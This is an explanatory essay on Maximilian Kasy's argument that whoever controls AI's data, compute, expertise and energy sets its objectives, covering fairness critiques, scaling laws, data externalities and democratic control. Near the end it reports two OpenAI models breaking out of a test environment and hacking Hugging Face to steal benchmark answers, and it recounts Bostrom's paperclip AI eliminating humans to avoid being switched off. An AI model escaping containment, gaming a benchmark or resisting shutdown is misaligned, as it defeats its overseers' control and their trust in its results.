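# Maximilian Kasy's "means of prediction": who controls AI's data and compute, and whose goals it serves

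## From algorithmic fairness to the choice of objectives, 2020 to 2023

Maximilian Kasy, an economist at the University of Oxford, argues in *The Means of Prediction* (2025) that whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy needed to build artificial intelligence decides the objectives of AI systems. He sees the main conflict over AI as one between different people, not between people and machines. He proposes democratic control, which would give people affected by automated decisions a say in those objectives.

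In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a New York research center on inequality, Kasy described studying mathematics and then statistics, and for a long time keeping that technical work separate from an interest in inequality and politics. Kasy earned a doctorate at Berkeley and held posts at UCLA and Harvard before Oxford, according to INET Oxford, the economics institute where Kasy is a research fellow. Kasy teaches the theory of machine learning there and also studies pilot programs for basic income and guaranteed jobs. The book's argument grew out of papers and talks that combined the technical work with the interest in inequality and politics.

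### Objectives, predictions and decisions

Kasy defines AI as systems that make decisions automatically and that people build to maximize a measurable reward. This reward, or objective, can also be a quantity to minimize. A social media feed may be built to maximize clicks on ads, and a face-recognition system to minimize mistaken identities. The definition covers both a bank's credit scoring and a chatbot, whose underlying model learns by predicting the next word of a text.

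Most of the systems at issue rest on supervised learning, which Kasy (2024) explains in *The Political Economy of AI*. A bank, for example, has records of past borrowers, each with features X, such as income and earlier debts, and an outcome Y, whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches for a function g that predicts Y from X with the smallest average error. A very flexible function can fit the past borrowers perfectly and still fail on new ones, a problem called overfitting, so developers hold back some of the records and test the function on those.

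To turn a prediction into a decision, the bank also needs a threshold c, and it lends when the predicted chance of repayment is at least c. The threshold depends on what a loan costs the bank and what the bank wants from lending, so it can't be determined from the records of past borrowers alone. Those records also show repayment only for people who received loans, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

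Alignment means getting an AI system to act as intended, but this definition doesn't specify whose intentions count. According to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, alignment fails when people give machines objectives that imperfectly match their own. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips gets rid of humans because they might switch it off. That would be an extreme case of existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

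*No Data in the Void* (Kasy 2019) applied the paperclip story to a more everyday case. Suppose an employment agency uses an algorithm that maximizes the share of proposed matches that end in a job, and penalizes people who turn a proposal down. It may then steer jobseekers into work below their skills, and their wages will fall. Kasy argued more generally that someone has to choose the objective, because data cannot, and that the choice benefits some people at the expense of others. Leaving it to the market is also such a choice, since the market weights people in proportion to their disposable income.

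### Fairness, inequality and power

Much of the public argument about algorithms at that time concerned discrimination. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), Kasy and Rediet Abebe objected to how research on algorithmic fairness had defined "fairness". The paper appeared in the proceedings of a computer science conference in 2021.

Their set-up has a decision-maker, such as a firm, a court or a school, who decides for each person whether to give a treatment W, which equals 1 for yes and 0 for no. The treatment might be a job or a college place. M is the return to the decision-maker from treating that person, for instance the worker's productivity. Kasy and Abebe also call M "merit", and keep the quotation marks. With c as the cost of a treatment, the decision-maker wants to maximize

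μ = E[W · (M − c)],

where E stands for the average over all the people considered. Since nobody can observe M in advance, the decision-maker predicts it from each person's features and treats everyone whose predicted M exceeds c.

They concentrate on a standard of fairness called predictive parity, which requires the average M among treated people to be the same in each protected group, such as each race or gender. If M is either 0 or 1 and a profit-maximizing employer can predict it perfectly, the employer hires exactly the people with M = 1. The average M among those hired is then 1 in every group, so the employer is fair by definition, however few people from one group are hired.

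Kasy and Abebe raise three objections to such definitions. First, the definitions allow any inequality that "merit" justifies, although "merit" is only the decision-maker's objective, and they do not account for the causes of differences in merit. Second, they cover only treatment inside the algorithm, not whether that treatment adds to or offsets inequality outside it. Third, they compare groups but leave out inequality within each group.

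One of their constructed cases illustrates the last objection. An employer hires everyone worth more than the wage, and the people hired from one group have an average merit of 2, compared with 1.5 for the other. When a new rule requires parity, the employer complies by turning away the less productive half of the group with the lower average. Nobody in the other group gains a job, and the variance of people's outcomes rises from 1.24 to 1.61.

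Kasy and Abebe acknowledge two limits to the critique. Because real employers predict badly, profit and parity can conflict, and the fairness test then does constrain employers. Definitions of fairness based on "disparate impact" do not refer to merit, so the first objection does not apply to them.

They propose two questions in place of fairness. One is how an algorithm affects inequality in outcomes that matter to the people it is used on, such as income or time in jail. They examined this question using data from COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. They compared the actual scores with two hypothetical alternatives. In one, Black defendants' scores drop by a point and white defendants' scores rise by a point. In the other, the scores predict reoffending perfectly.

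| Scores | Share who reoffended among those scoring above 4 (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Interquartile range of days in jail, all defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 23.8 |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 25.0 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 59.9 |

Parity improves from each row to the next, while the range that covers the middle half of jail times widens from 24 days to 60. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between the groups grows at each step, but the racial gap in jail time rises from about 12 days to 23.5 and then falls to 23.0. The jail times are estimates that assume scores are as good as random among defendants with the same recorded features. In their slides *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making* (2021), Abebe and Kasy call this assumption "not credible, but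 useful for illustration". The exercise is best read as proof that fairness can improve while equality declines in realistic data, not as a measurement of what COMPAS does.

Their other question is who gets to pick the objective. To put a number on power, Kasy and Abebe run a standard tool of welfare economics backward. An economist usually begins with welfare weights, which state how much a gain to each person counts, and looks for the policy with the largest weighted gain after costs. Kasy and Abebe begin with the policy and ask which weights would make it the best one. If people with features X receive the treatment, their implied weight must be larger than

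c / E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X],

the cost of treatment divided by the average gain that such people get from it. If they do not receive it, their weight must be smaller than that.

In a hypothetical example, a training place costs $1,000. An agency admits applicants who would each gain $2,000 and rejects others who would each gain $4,000. These decisions imply a weight above 0.5 for the admitted applicants and below 0.25 for the rejected ones, so the agency acts as if a dollar for the first group were worth more than twice a dollar for the second.

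Kasy and Abebe offer these weights as "one measure of the effective social power of different individuals". That reading is generous, because the weights measure whose interests a decision serves, and those people may not have made it. A children's hospital's decisions, for example, would yield high weights for patients who had no say in them. Identifying who set the objective requires looking at ownership and control. Kasy and Abebe ask who controls data about individuals and who picks the algorithms that use them, but they leave the answer to later work.

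### Alignment as a problem of measurement

In the same months, Kasy was working with Abebe on a second project, "Multitasking, surrogate outcomes, and the alignment problem". In slides from that autumn, *The social impact of algorithmic decision making*, Kasy (2020) summarizes the project's idea that one source of the alignment problem is "lack of observability". Kasy's *Research* list shows no finished paper under the project's title, but the argument reappears in the 2023 working paper.

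It borrows from two older literatures about people acting on a number that stands in for what they care about. In the economics of multitasking, which goes back to Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in 1991, an employer who pays for the tasks that are easy to measure draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores teach to the test. The second literature, on surrogate outcomes, comes from medical statistics, where researchers may have to judge a drug by blood pressure because deaths take too long to observe.

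Kasy concludes that, in AI, the damage grows as the algorithm gets better at optimizing, because an optimizer disregards whatever nobody has measured. He also concludes that engineers cannot fix this with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's objectives from their behavior. The method can correct the weights on things already measured but cannot add things that were left out. In some settings, he argues, it may be better not to deploy a powerful optimizer at all.

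This diagnosis applies no matter who is in charge. Even a hospital under perfect democratic control would have to pick something measurable, and would overlook the rest. The diagnosis is somewhat at odds with Kasy's claim that conflicts between people are the central issue, but he has kept both.

### The discussion of Acemoglu

The phrase "means of prediction" goes back at least to February 2021, when Abebe and Kasy put "ownership of the means of prediction" on a slide and explained these means as data and algorithms. In the interview with the Stone Center, Kasy later called the phrase "one of my better shower thoughts" and an allusion to Marx's means of production.

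That year they also joined a *Boston Review* forum on an essay by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *Redesigning AI*, Acemoglu argued that AI research puts too much into automating work and too little into making workers more productive, according to MIT Sloan's summary, *The AI road not taken*. In their reply, "The Means of Prediction", Abebe and Kasy expected little from the ethics of managers and engineers, because companies exist to make a profit. They argued that pressure had to come from outside, from unions, journalists, courts and legislators.

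In October 2022, Kasy returned to Acemoglu's work in *Democratic control of the means of prediction* (Kasy 2022). He agreed with Acemoglu that technical progress creates winners and losers, that its direction depends on social decisions, and that benefits for most people require democratic control. They differed over how to characterize AI, which Acemoglu treats as a production technology. In his model, output depends on capital, technology and different types of workers, and each worker earns what one more worker of the same type would add to output. A new technology can therefore raise total output but lower wages for some type of worker, if it reduces how much one more worker of that type would add.

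Kasy treated AI as automated decision-making, in which a system uses recorded data to choose actions to maximize a stream of rewards. This description is compatible with Acemoglu's, but the two draw attention to different harms. Acemoglu's framework covers effects on wages but mostly leaves out people such as a defendant kept in jail because of a risk score or a reader whose feed has become unpleasant. Kasy's framework includes these cases and leads to three questions: who chooses the objective, who controls the data, and who controls the hardware and software.

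The 2022 slides include the definition of the reward among the means of prediction. In the 2023 working paper, Kasy separates objectives from the means to obtain them, which are data and computing infrastructure. The book adds expertise and energy to the means. Under the 2022 definition, it is trivially true that whoever controls the means controls the objective, because choosing the objective is one of the means. Once the means are only inputs, this becomes an empirical claim that could be false.

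### The four premises of 2023

Kasy (2023), in *The political economy of AI*, a talk given in February of that year, reduced the position to four statements. The working paper followed in April, and *The political economy of AI* (2026), its version in an Oxford handbook on algorithmic governance, keeps all four:

1. AI systems maximize a single, measurable objective.
2. People have different objectives, so AI systems create winners and losers.
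3. Judging AI for society as a whole means trading some people's gains against other people's losses.
4. Bringing the objectives of AI into line with social welfare takes democratic control of algorithms, data and computing infrastructure.

Social welfare here is a measure of how well a society is doing that weighs the gains and losses of all its members.

Premise 1 is Kasy's definition of AI as systems that maximize a reward, and a definition cannot be refuted. Whether an actual product fits the definition is an empirical question. Kasy's survey of the main machine learning methods supports the premise for training, since each method has an objective that can be written in one line. But a product that combines several trained parts may not have a single overall objective.

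Premise 2 is a strong empirical claim, since the working paper says that AI systems "(almost) always" produce winners and losers. The support for it consists of cases, which in the February talk include sales platforms that set prices to maximize monopoly profits and hiring algorithms that select candidates who will not join a union. These cases are plausible, but they do not establish how general the pattern is.

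Premise 3 combines a logical claim with a moral one. If a policy helps some people and hurts others, any overall verdict on it weighs them against each other, whether or not anyone admits it. Treating individual welfare as the right thing to weigh is a moral position. Kasy grants that it rules out the views of libertarians, who call an outcome just if it arose from voluntary exchange, and of people who value greatness in culture or science regardless of its effect on anyone's welfare. He also concedes in the talk that there is no "objective" way to pick the weights.

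Premise 4 makes an empirical claim, that companies bound to maximize profit will not choose objectives that serve society broadly, and a moral one, that self-determination is good in itself. It does not follow from the other three premises, because a reader who accepts those could still prefer an expert regulator or a tax on measured harms. Kasy's own list of outside pressures includes taxation and consumer boycotts, which change what is profitable but leave the company to choose the objective.

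Changing an algorithm's objective can change its decisions even when its predictions stay the same. Suppose a social media company can show one of two posts. Its model predicts that for every 100 views, post A will get 12 clicks and upset 5 people, while post B will get 9 clicks and upset 1. A feed that maximizes clicks shows A. If the company instead subtracts a weight λ for each person upset, post A scores 12 − 5λ and post B scores 9 − λ, so the feed switches to B once λ exceeds 0.75.

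When the feed shows A, the problem depends on what the company knows. If it counts clicks but doesn't measure upset, it has the observability problem of 2020, and better measurement might help. If it has both numbers and leaves λ at zero because clicks bring in advertising money, the feed is doing what the company wants. Kasy thinks real social networks fit this second case, and that damage to democracy or to teenagers' mental health is "unfortunate collateral damage" from the company's point of view. In terms of the 2020 paper's welfare weights, a company that has both numbers and still shows A gives avoiding one upset user less than three-quarters of the weight it gives a click.

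## The 2025 book's central claim: whoever controls the inputs sets the objectives

The social media company in this example can leave λ at zero because it owns the feed, the records of users' clicks and the computers that run the model. In *The Means of Prediction*, Kasy generalizes from such cases, claiming that whoever controls the inputs to AI (data, computing power or "compute", expertise and energy) chooses its objectives. A few months after the book came out, *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) added an account of how data and compute improve a model's performance.

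### The four inputs

An algorithm can learn only the patterns in its data. Language models learn from text, and Kasy writes that developers now use essentially the whole internet, including transcripts of YouTube videos. Systems that make decisions about individuals need records about individuals, which platforms, banks and employers collect in the course of business. A lender without repayment histories can't build a good credit score, so the companies that hold such records decide who can make these predictions.

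Developers also pay people to rate a language model's answers, and train the model to give answers that rate well. Some of the raters are low-wage workers in countries such as Kenya and Venezuela, who read and flag descriptions of violence and abuse. Kasy argues that an owner's values enter a model most explicitly at this stage, because raters follow criteria that somebody specified. His example is Grok, the chatbot controlled by Elon Musk, which began to produce far-right and antisemitic posts.

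The compute needed to train a model is roughly the model's size multiplied by the number of training steps, so large models need large numbers of specialized chips. In the book review *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, Tao (2026) reports Kasy's view that the cost of chips, cloud services and server farms pushes the industry toward monopoly and draws states into competition. The companies that own this equipment decide which large models to train and on what terms others can rent it.

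Expertise is harder to own. According to Tao, Kasy stresses that building a good model takes practical experience and trial and error as well as formal knowledge. Companies have to hire people with that experience, which gives those people bargaining power.

AI chips run on electricity, and Kasy told the Stone Center in an interview that all the major tech companies were investing in nuclear power startups to supply their data centers. The centers also need very clean water for cooling, and he said that in some poorer communities they take it from the drinking water supply. Energy looks more like a constraint on AI companies than a source of leverage for them. Whoever can grant or refuse a grid connection or a water permit has the leverage.

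The largest AI companies own much of their data and compute but depend on other people for expertise and energy. Kasy's claim that controlling the inputs lets these companies set AI's objectives is therefore strongest for data and compute.

### The comparison with enclosure

In a March 2026 review of the book, the MIT economist David Autor raised the objection that cereal companies also use data, computers, expertise and energy, yet nobody calls for democratic control of breakfast cereal, and that people who dislike a product can stop buying it. He answered the objection with a comparison Kasy draws between AI and the enclosure of common land.

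From the Middle Ages to the 17th century, British landowners turned land that villagers had used in common into private property. Marx used the term "primitive accumulation" for this kind of process, in which people gain capital outside the market. In the Stone Center interview, Kasy applied the term to companies that train language models on the work of Wikipedia contributors, journalists and many others, and then own the result. Autor concludes that AI companies are reassigning property rights on their own authority, which goes beyond ordinary selling. People who refuse to buy a chatbot subscription still can't remove their writing from the model by doing so.

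Autor acknowledges a weak point in the comparison. Villagers who lost a common could no longer graze animals on it, but a writer still has an article after a company has copied it. Autor replies that this makes little practical difference if the model then takes over the writer's work. That reply is reasonable, but it means the harm depends on how many writers, illustrators and translators AI displaces. The comparison also fits public text much better than a bank's records of its own loans. For those records, Kasy relies on a separate argument about data externalities, the effects of one person's data on other people.

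Autor grants that enclosure made farming more productive, but the complaint is that the gains went to few people and the rest had almost no say. Autor notes that Kasy does not fully address whether his argument is specific to AI or applies to corporate power in general.

Unlike the old enclosures, this one is still before the courts. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, counted 142 lawsuits in the United States over training data by September 2026. Butterick, who represents plaintiffs in eight of them, reported that the US government had backed the companies in one case, arguing that training on copyrighted works is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. If the companies lose, authors will regain some bargaining power, but the cost of licenses could shut out smaller developers.

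### The production function of AI

Economists call the relationship between inputs and output a production function. For AI, Kasy measures output by how well a system does on its objective, which for a predictive system means making small errors. Some errors come from underfitting, when a model is too simple to pick up real patterns. Others come from overfitting, when a model fits accidents in its data. More data reduces overfitting because the accidents average out. A more complex model, which takes more compute, reduces underfitting but makes overfitting worse. Extra compute therefore helps only if there is enough data.

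A scaling law puts numbers on this relationship. It is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. Kasy uses one from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

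N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. D is the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words, in the training text. L is the loss, a measure of error that falls as the model assigns more probability to the token that comes next. The constant E = 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain what a writer will put next. The term with A = 406.4 is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with B = 410.7 is the extra loss from limited training.

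Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. At that loss, a model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 14%, compared with 18% for a perfect predictor.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found problems with the constants when they reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and refitted the formula. They reported that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published formula less accurate. Their version has E = 1.82, A = 482 and B = 2,085, with exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. The table applies both sets of constants to the same cases.

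| Model | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the parameters, same data | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| Same parameters, ten times the data | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| Unlimited parameters, same data | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited parameters and data | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Multiplying either the parameters or the data by ten takes about ten times the compute and lowers the loss by less than a tenth of a point. With the 2022 constants, if the data stay fixed, the loss stays above about 1.85 however large the model is. Those constants also make extra data look more valuable than extra parameters, but the corrected 2024 constants don't. Kasy still cites the 2022 exponents, but his general conclusions hold under both versions, because both show diminishing returns and a minimum loss that more compute can't lower.

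Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing model size and data in equal proportion, and that advice has held up better than their constants. Besiroglu and colleagues reached a compatible result, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it again.

The formula omits expertise and energy, and the omission of expertise matters. Before Chinchilla, Google DeepMind had used about the same compute to train Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens of data. With the 2022 constants, the formula gives Gopher a loss of about 1.99. Dividing the same compute better between parameters and data therefore lowered the loss by slightly more than a tenfold increase in Chinchilla's parameters would. This shows that expertise can replace a great deal of compute, though Kasy may still be right to infer from scaling laws that no company could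 come to dominate AI through clever algorithm design alone.

### Will scarce data limit progress?

Kasy expects a shortage of data to become the main limit on AI. Developers of language models have already used most of the text there is. They have tried lower-quality text, human ratings, problems with known answers, and more compute when a model answers a question. He accepts that each has helped but expects none to overcome the limit.

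He makes an exception for games such as chess and go, where programs learned by playing vast numbers of games against themselves. The rules determine who won, so a program with enough compute can produce its own training data. The importance of this exception depends on how many other tasks are like chess. Mathematics problems with checkable answers and programming tasks with automatic tests are similar, because a model can make many attempts, a program can check them, and training can reinforce whatever worked. The floor in the scaling law does not apply to this kind of learning, because the law describes errors in predicting a fixed supply of text.

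The evidence from 2026 counts against a general limit. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that AI systems have made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) analyzes data from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, mostly on software tasks, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. The length of tasks that closed models can complete about half the time has been doubling about every five and a half months.

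AI has done less well on open-ended work, and Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between such work and verifiable tasks. When they had AI agents carry out research and write papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This fits Kasy's view, since no program can reliably score a research paper and expert judgments are slow and expensive to collect, but it does not show that missing data caused the failure. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

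Kasy also gives examples from outside language. In January 2026 he wrote that statistical learning had not yet produced safe self-driving cars, though he thought the billions of hours of footage gathered by companies such as Tesla might one day be enough. By November, Kapoor and colleagues had referred in passing to self-driving cars as "safer than humans". They gave no figures, but if they are right, Kasy's example is out of date. His theory could still be correct, because companies can keep collecting driving data.

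His example from economics is that the United States has had only one recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, and no algorithm can create another to learn from. But human forecasters have the same problem, so a shortage of past cases can limit how good any forecast gets without keeping AI behind people. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on standard forecasting questions. Their performance is less clear on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

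Kasy argues that reliable genomic prediction would take more genomes than there are living people, because genes act in combination. Roughly 20,000 human genes form about 200 million pairs and more than a trillion groups of three, but there are only about 8 billion people. The argument is weaker if most combinations have no effect, since researchers could then learn the important ones from far fewer genomes.

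Kasy was too pessimistic about skills that a program can check. His prediction is more plausible for the decisions about people that concern him most. To find out whether a new kind of borrower will repay, a bank has to make the loans and wait, because it can't learn this by having a model play against itself.

### Does the cost of scale keep control in few hands?

Kasy also argues from the scaling laws that if better models take far more data and compute, only very rich organizations can build the best ones. He notes that OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion by early 2026 and had spent much of it on compute. He writes that the race for scale has made it impossible for non-commercial groups to compete.

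Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the main counterevidence. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight models as of December 3, 2026 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

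Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it cost half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). In September 2026, Mozilla put the price of the best open model at 60% of the leading closed model's.

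The short lag and the lower prices weaken Kasy's conclusion as it applies to the use of AI. A university or a union can download a model that is a few months behind the best and train it further toward its own objective, and the company that released the model can't take it back. The largest models still need expensive servers.

They have less effect on who builds the models, because a model can be cheap to use and still very expensive to train. Companies also make most of the leading open-weight models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu among the makers, and any of them could keep its next model closed. Fewer groups, such as the nonprofit institute Ai2, also publish their training data and code. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided all the information about training data that the standard definition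 of open-source AI requires.

Kasy's statement about non-commercial groups has exceptions. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. This shows that a public body can build a language model without a tech company, though not that it can keep up with the best models. Both leaders in Raschka's comparison come from companies.

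The gap could also widen. *What comes next with open models*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, observes that open developers keep pace on much smaller budgets. But *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), also from Interconnects, identifies an area where closed companies could pull ahead, possibly by training their models directly on user feedback. A company with hundreds of millions of users would have more of this data than a company whose models people download and run elsewhere.

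On this evidence, few organizations can build the best models, but many can use and adapt slightly older ones. How much power the lead gives depends on the task. An employer screening job applications loses little by using a three-month-old model, while a military or a hedge fund might lose a lot.

### Choosing an objective and achieving it

Control of the inputs helps determine who can choose an objective, but it is not the only factor. A bank's credit model can run on an ordinary computer, and the bank chooses the model's objective mainly because it has the money to lend. Similarly, a court can act on a risk score because the law lets it detain people. Cheap open-weight models do not change this. Even if every user of a social network downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, they would still have no say over their feeds, because the company would still own the network.

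Whether a system will pursue the objective its owner chose is a separate question. In the Stone Center interview, Kasy dismissed stories of AI taking over on the grounds that "it's all about a number that some human picks". Tao objects that what a large neural network learns may differ from its formal objective. For example, a system trained to predict exam results may rely on hidden proxies that nobody intended.

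Kasy treats Grok's antisemitic posts as a case of an owner's values entering a model. On this reading, control of the inputs gave Musk the chatbot he wanted. But Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". If Musk is right, his company had the data, chips, engineers and electricity and still got a chatbot that did something he had not chosen.

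## The proposed remedy: democratic control of AI's objectives

Kasy thinks that letting people decide who gets their data can't prevent the main harms of AI, even though companies can set AI's objectives partly because they hold such data. He argues that machine learning depends on patterns across many people and hardly at all on any one person's record. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people roughly this kind of control by letting them withhold data about themselves, have it deleted, or trade it for a service.

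### Why individual data rights are not enough

Even a very strong form of privacy leaves the problem in place. Differential privacy guarantees that published results barely change whether or not they draw on any one person's data. Let D be a set of records, D′ the same set without one person's record, and M a procedure that adds random noise to a result before publishing it. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

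Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. With ε = 0.1, one person's decision to take part changes the probability of any result by at most about 11%.

Kasy uses the example of a health insurer to show what this guarantee does not cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people share a visible trait, such as an occupation, and 10,000 of them give their health records to a research institute. Of these volunteers, 3,000 have a certain disease. The institute adds random noise of about ten people to the count, which gives ε = 0.1, and publishes the result as 3,008. One record changes the true count by at most one, so anyone who sees the published number learns almost nothing about any individual volunteer.

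The insurer can still work out that about 30% of people with the trait have the disease. If the rate among everyone else is 5%, the insurer may refuse cover to anyone with the trait. The 90,000 people who shared nothing then lose their insurance along with the volunteers. No single volunteer could have prevented this by staying out, because the insurer would have reached the same conclusion from 9,999 records.

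This is a data externality, and Kasy compares it to carbon emissions, which barely affect the person who causes them but do great damage when everyone emits. In *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, Kasy adds that differential privacy can leave people collectively worse off. He imagines employers who want to avoid hiring anyone who will have children or older relatives to care for. Jobseekers normally keep such plans to themselves. A differentially private survey makes it safe for each of them to answer, so they have no reason to hold back, and employers learn to predict who will become a carer from other information in their applications.

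The harm depends on how people use the predictions, though. On *Not Inevitable*, the Economics for Inclusive Prosperity podcast, Kasy pointed out that a prediction of cancer risk could also direct preventive care to the people who need it. A law that stopped insurers from refusing people over predicted illness would protect everyone with the trait, without a new body to govern the data. The example proves that individual consent isn't enough, but it doesn't prove Kasy's stronger conclusion that democratic control by the people in the data is the only solution.

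Data externalities also give Kasy a partial answer to Autor's question about whether the argument is specific to AI. They arise only when someone learns patterns across people, not when an official or a fixed rule judges each person on that person's own data. Kasy's other arguments, about profit and who has a say in a company, would apply to many industries.

His second reason for doubting individual rights is that refusing is often impractical. People use a social network because others are on it, so anyone who leaves over its data collection loses contact with them. Kasy calls these networks "artificial natural monopolies" because the companies create this dependence by blocking interoperability, the ability of users on one service to reach users on another. Phone companies allow it, so customers can switch without losing touch with anyone. Regulators could require social networks to do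 the same, which would give users a real choice about their data without a vote on AI's objectives.

### Who has leverage over the companies

Kasy argues that because companies choose objectives that maximize profit, outsiders have to change what is profitable. He looks for "agents of change", people or organizations with the motives and the power to bring AI's objectives closer to social welfare.

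Data labelers could stop rating a model's answers, and gig workers could stop accepting jobs from an app. Consumers could stop using a product after a scandal, which gives the journalists who report on it influence too. Courts can make a harmful objective expensive by awarding damages. Legislators and regulators can use competition, copyright, privacy and anti-discrimination law, as well as technical standards.

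The people with the strongest reasons to act often have the least leverage. Labelers earn low wages, and companies can look for workers in other countries. Consumers rarely organize and may depend on the network they want to leave. Kasy, who has researched basic income, told the podcast that unions could see it as "an unlimited, tax-financed strike fund", since it would let people refuse bad work.

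Engineers have more bargaining power, but Kasy expects as little from appeals to their ethics as he did in the 2021 reply to Acemoglu.

### What engineers have been able to change

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies publicly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatories, they warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that, because of competition, no company or country wanted to slow down alone.

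*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories were not asking for an immediate slowdown. Their statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that the breach shook even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

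OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi). On September 12, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Three days later, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that President Trump had rejected the idea and that Congress remained divided and inactive. The companies kept asking, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all calling for strict limits on the same day.

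These events are weak evidence about how much power engineers have over their employers. The letter's signatories did not threaten to strike or resign, and they included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The companies may have changed their position because of the Hugging Face breach rather than the letter. The letter was also about the speed of development, and nothing in it would give people affected by AI a say in AI's objectives.

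The events support Kasy's view that good intentions achieve little under competitive pressure, but they fit less well with his picture of companies that want to regulate themselves, because the companies' leaders asked for outside limits. Garekar reported that Trump and his allies called the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving.

An earlier letter was a better test because it opposed something that would have brought the companies revenue. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes nearly a thousand employees urging both companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic ruled out the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement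 Anthropic had rejected.

The government evidently has leverage over these companies. Nolan also reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of a model after officials examined its capabilities. Nolan described these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. A government can therefore use its leverage over profits for any purpose it chooses, including one that most of the people affected would reject.

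### The argument from competition with China

Garekar reported that Trump opposed a slowdown because he saw AI as a contest with China that the United States had to lead. The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik had asked at a talk on Kasy's book how the idea of a race with China affects the case for changing who controls AI. According to Geyiktepe, who wrote up the talk for the Harvard Kennedy School, Kasy replied that such arguments make "contingent choices" look "objectively necessary". He added that redistributing control of AI within the United States would not endanger the country's position in global competition.

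That reply is convincing for many of the systems Kasy discusses. Competition with China doesn't require Facebook to maximize ad clicks or employers to screen out future parents. The reply is weaker for the most advanced models, because a public body that slowed or redirected their training could help a foreign rival. How much it would help depends on what the rival does. Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

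### Disclosing objectives

In his interview with the Stone Center, Kasy suggested that laws could require companies and agencies to disclose the objectives of their AI systems and then let the people affected help set those objectives.

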